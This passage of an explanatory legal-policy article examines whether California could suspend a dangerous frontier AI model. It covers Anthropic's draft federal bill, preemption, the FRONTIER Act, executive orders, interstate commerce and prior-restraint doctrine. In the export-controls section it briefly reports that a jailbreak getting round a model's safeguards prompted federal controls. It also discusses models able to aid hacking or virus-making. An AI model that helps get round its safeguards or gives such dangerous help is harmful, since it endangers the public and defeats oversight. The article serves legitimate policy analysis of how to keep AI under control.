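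Loose drafting might explain a disclosure clause that covered too many state laws, but it less convincingly explains a provision aimed at state courts that suspend dangerous models, because someone presumably chose to include that provision.

The two proposals could still be consistent if Anthropic saw the state power as a stopgap. The framework would leave states with full authority until Congress passed a strong law, so California could act in 2027 and hand over to the federal government later. The weakness is that California would lose its power the day the federal law took effect, whether or not the Commerce Department ever used its own.

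### Whether the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic was on the defensive by 20 October. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model.

Calvin's argument rests on what governments can already do. California can seek an injunction under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, as Bonta has done against OpenAI. The federal government can use export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Masnick (2026) reports that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) prompted the controls after Amazon, one of Anthropic's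 largest investors, reported it to the government, and that Anthropic shut down access to the models in response to the controls.

The draft would weaken the states' authority. Bonta's claims might survive because the draft leaves consumer protection law in place, but a judge who agreed with him might still be unable to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Its effect on the federal government is less clear. Cimino wrote that the new power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. Commerce imposed the June controls itself, so a ban on suspensions by other departments would not obviously prevent it from doing so again. Commerce would also gain explicit authority to stop a model inside the United States before it had hurt anyone, which export controls do not provide. A determined Commerce Department might therefore find it easier to stop a dangerous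 model than it does today. But if the department were friendly to the company, understaffed or unconvinced, nobody else could step in.

Critics also objected that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. This matters less than it may seem, because a judge in an ordinary injunction case does not have to defer to the attorney general's view of the facts either. The lack of deference would be a disadvantage, though, compared with a system in which Commerce ordered the shutdown and a court only checked whether Commerce had enough evidence.

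Mowshowitz points out that even under the workplace safety law Cimino used as a comparison, the government can get a restraining order without first notifying the employer. He also thinks the evaluator would often be the government's only source of information inside the lab, and under the draft the lab would choose the evaluator.

Another complaint was that the draft could not adapt. Hashim writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules after the states had lost their own. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, argued that a law overriding so many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

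### The FRONTIER Act

Most critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. FRONTIER would also set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, which Anthropic's draft lacks.

The two bills are much closer on state law. Hashim reports that FRONTIER would also displace SB 53 and similar laws while sparing child safety rules. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft from June, apparently the one that became FRONTIER, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Either bill might therefore preempt a new California statute on blocking frontier models. But FRONTIER lacks the Anthropic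 bill's additional bar on suspensions by state courts, so it would leave Bonta a better chance of getting an injunction under general consumer law.

Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on companies' security, failures to contain a model and automated research. But he argues that the draft should have been stronger because it was circulated after the summer's incidents, while FRONTIER dates from before most of them became public.

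### Anthropic's reply and its later position

Cimino defended preemption as a normal part of American law, citing the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. He said preemption for AI safety should be narrow, even "scalpel-like".

Neither example is very narrow. In a 1983 case about California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, the US Supreme Court said the federal government had taken over almost the whole field of nuclear safety. The moratorium survived only because the court accepted that California's reasons were economic. Under a similar rule for AI, the state could not block a model for being dangerous. In 2008 the court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device bars most state-law suits for damages, but Cimino said Anthropic's draft would preserve that kind of liability.

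A nuclear plant also needs a federal license before it can operate, and a high-risk medical device generally needs federal approval before doctors can use it. Anthropic's draft would take safety powers away from the states without requiring a federal agency to approve a model first.

Cimino's political argument was better. Some members of Congress will not vote for an AI safety law unless it restrains the states, so a bill without preemption might never pass. Democrats have since won both chambers and will take control in January, but President Trump can still veto a bill.

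Anthropic then moved toward giving states a larger role. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation that included testing, evaluators working inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release.

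| Document | Who could stop a model | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|
| June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Full authority unless Congress passes a strong law |
| Draft bill, last edited 29 September | A federal court, at Commerce's request | No suspensions over catastrophic risk |
| Letter to Newsom, 15 October | A California court, at the attorney general's request | A central role |
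| Amodei's November essay | The government, through a defined process | Free to go further in most areas |

The November position would probably allow a California court order, depending on what "most areas" covers. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by 8 December, so nobody can yet check whether it has dropped the ban on state suspensions.

### Federal statutes as they stand

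Congress does not appear to have passed any law in 2026 that would displace a California order. On 3 December, Parekh still treated comprehensive AI legislation as something the next Congress would attempt. An earlier attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

A company could still argue that a state order conflicted with an existing federal law. The argument would be strongest if the federal government was using the model. States cannot control federal operations, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain defense contracts first. If a California judge stopped all use of a model that the military relied on, the federal government would probably get the order lifted at least for military use. A bill could avoid the dispute by exempting lawful federal use, as SB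 53's definition of catastrophic risk does.

A state court order to stop selling a model to ordinary customers does not appear to conflict with federal export controls. Those controls limit who abroad may use a model, but they do not give a company the right to sell it at home, so a company can obey both.

### What a presidential order can do

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also put some of the states' broadband money at risk.

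The order did not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. President George W. Bush once directed state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor a binding treaty had given the president that power. A California judge could likewise ignore a presidential instruction not to block AI models.

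Federal agencies can displace state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given them. A federal appeals court applied this limit in 2022, when it let California enforce its net neutrality law after the Federal Communications Commission repealed the national rules. The commission had classified broadband in a way that left it no authority to regulate net neutrality, so it could not stop the states from doing so. An agency trying to protect AI companies from California would need a statute that gave it power over AI models.

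The administration would have better arguments based on foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. If a president agreed with China on how the two countries would handle dangerous models, a company might argue that a California order undermined the deal. Trump's voluntary safety pact with AI companies would support such an argument much less, since TechSpot describes it as relying largely on the companies to police themselves.

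A president can also put pressure on California without displacing its law. The Justice Department can sue, and the state would have to spend time and money defending itself even if it won. Threats to cut federal funding may frighten legislators, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the president could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress.

### Interstate commerce

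The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long read this as also limiting the states when Congress has not acted. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, and courts can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state buys about 13% of the country's pork and produces almost none of it, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states, and dismissed the farmers' case.

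This helps California because an order against a dangerous model would not protect local companies from competition, and would often apply to a company in San Francisco. The state also has an obvious interest in preventing mass casualties among its residents.

But *Ross* involved sales inside California. An order that stopped a model's release everywhere would also affect a customer in New York who used the model on computers in Texas. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that made sellers pay artists a royalty when their work was resold. That part covered sales outside the state by California residents. A San Francisco developer could argue that it, too, may sell to New Yorkers without California's permission. The attorney general would answer that the engineers train, use and release the model in California, and that *Ross* has weakened some of the reasoning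 behind the 2015 decision. The state would have a much weaker case if the developer had its offices in Seattle and its computers in Texas.

The comparison of burdens and benefits could also go wrong for the state. Take the hypothetical hacking model, and suppose that a month's delay costs the company $200 million but lets it make repairs that prevent $400 million in expected damage. Nationally, the delay is clearly worthwhile. California has about 12% of the US population. If its share of both the sales and the damage is also 12%, the figures are:

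Benefit inside California: 0.12 × $400 million = $48 million

Cost outside California: 0.88 × $200 million = $176 million

A judge who counted only local benefits could find the burden more than three times as large as the benefit. The attorney general would reply that lost sales and lost lives cannot be compared. Three justices in *Ross* took roughly that view of pork prices and animal welfare, saying that judges have no way to weigh one against the other. But six of the nine justices would keep some form of the balancing test, so a company could still use it to challenge an order.

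A judge could avoid much of the problem with a narrower order that forbids the company to offer the model to people in California or to use it at its California offices. Such an order would be easier to defend in court but would give the public little protection, because a virus or cyberattack that began in Nevada could still reach California.

### Whether blocking a model is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts strongly presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

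A developer would argue that a model resembles a library or a newspaper because it answers questions and writes essays, and the company shapes what it says through training. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Customers could add that they have a right to receive information, and that blocking the whole model would suppress millions of harmless conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones.

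The state would answer that it wants to stop what the model does, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and that this is not expressing an opinion. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

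How the court ruled would probably depend on which activity the state wanted to stop:

- **Internal use.** Software agents that rewrite a company's code or run experiments communicate little to the public, so the developer's speech claim would be weak.
- **A service for customers.** Much of what a chatbot produces looks like speech. The state would do better with an order against the dangerous abilities alone, which would let the company offer the model once it had removed them.
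- **Publishing the weights.** This most resembles publishing a text. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because people cannot read them to learn an idea.

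California's own precedent is fairly favorable to the state. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California considered an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that the order was not a forbidden prior restraint because its purpose was to protect a trade secret, regardless of what the code expressed. An appeal court later threw out the order because the program had spread so widely that it was no longer a secret. An attorney general who waited until a model's weights had spread widely online could face the same objection.

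Information about weapons is a harder case because the information itself is dangerous. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the judge's decision. A court might be more willing to block a model that guides a novice through making a virus than it would be to block the article, since the model answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes. The developer would still argue that instructions are speech, and that the state must prove a much more certain and immediate danger than an ordinary injunction requires.

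If the First Amendment did apply, Anthropic's court procedure would be easier to defend than a state shutdown order. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected, and that any ban before the ruling must be brief. California's attorney general would do most of this under Anthropic's proposal, but an official who shut down a model first and left the company to sue would not.

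The attorney general would also be wise to call the company's lawyers before seeking an emergency order, even if the hearing is only an hour away. California's ordinary rules sometimes let a judge act without hearing from the company, but in 1968 the Supreme Court threw out a ten-day restraining order against a white supremacist group's rally because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group.
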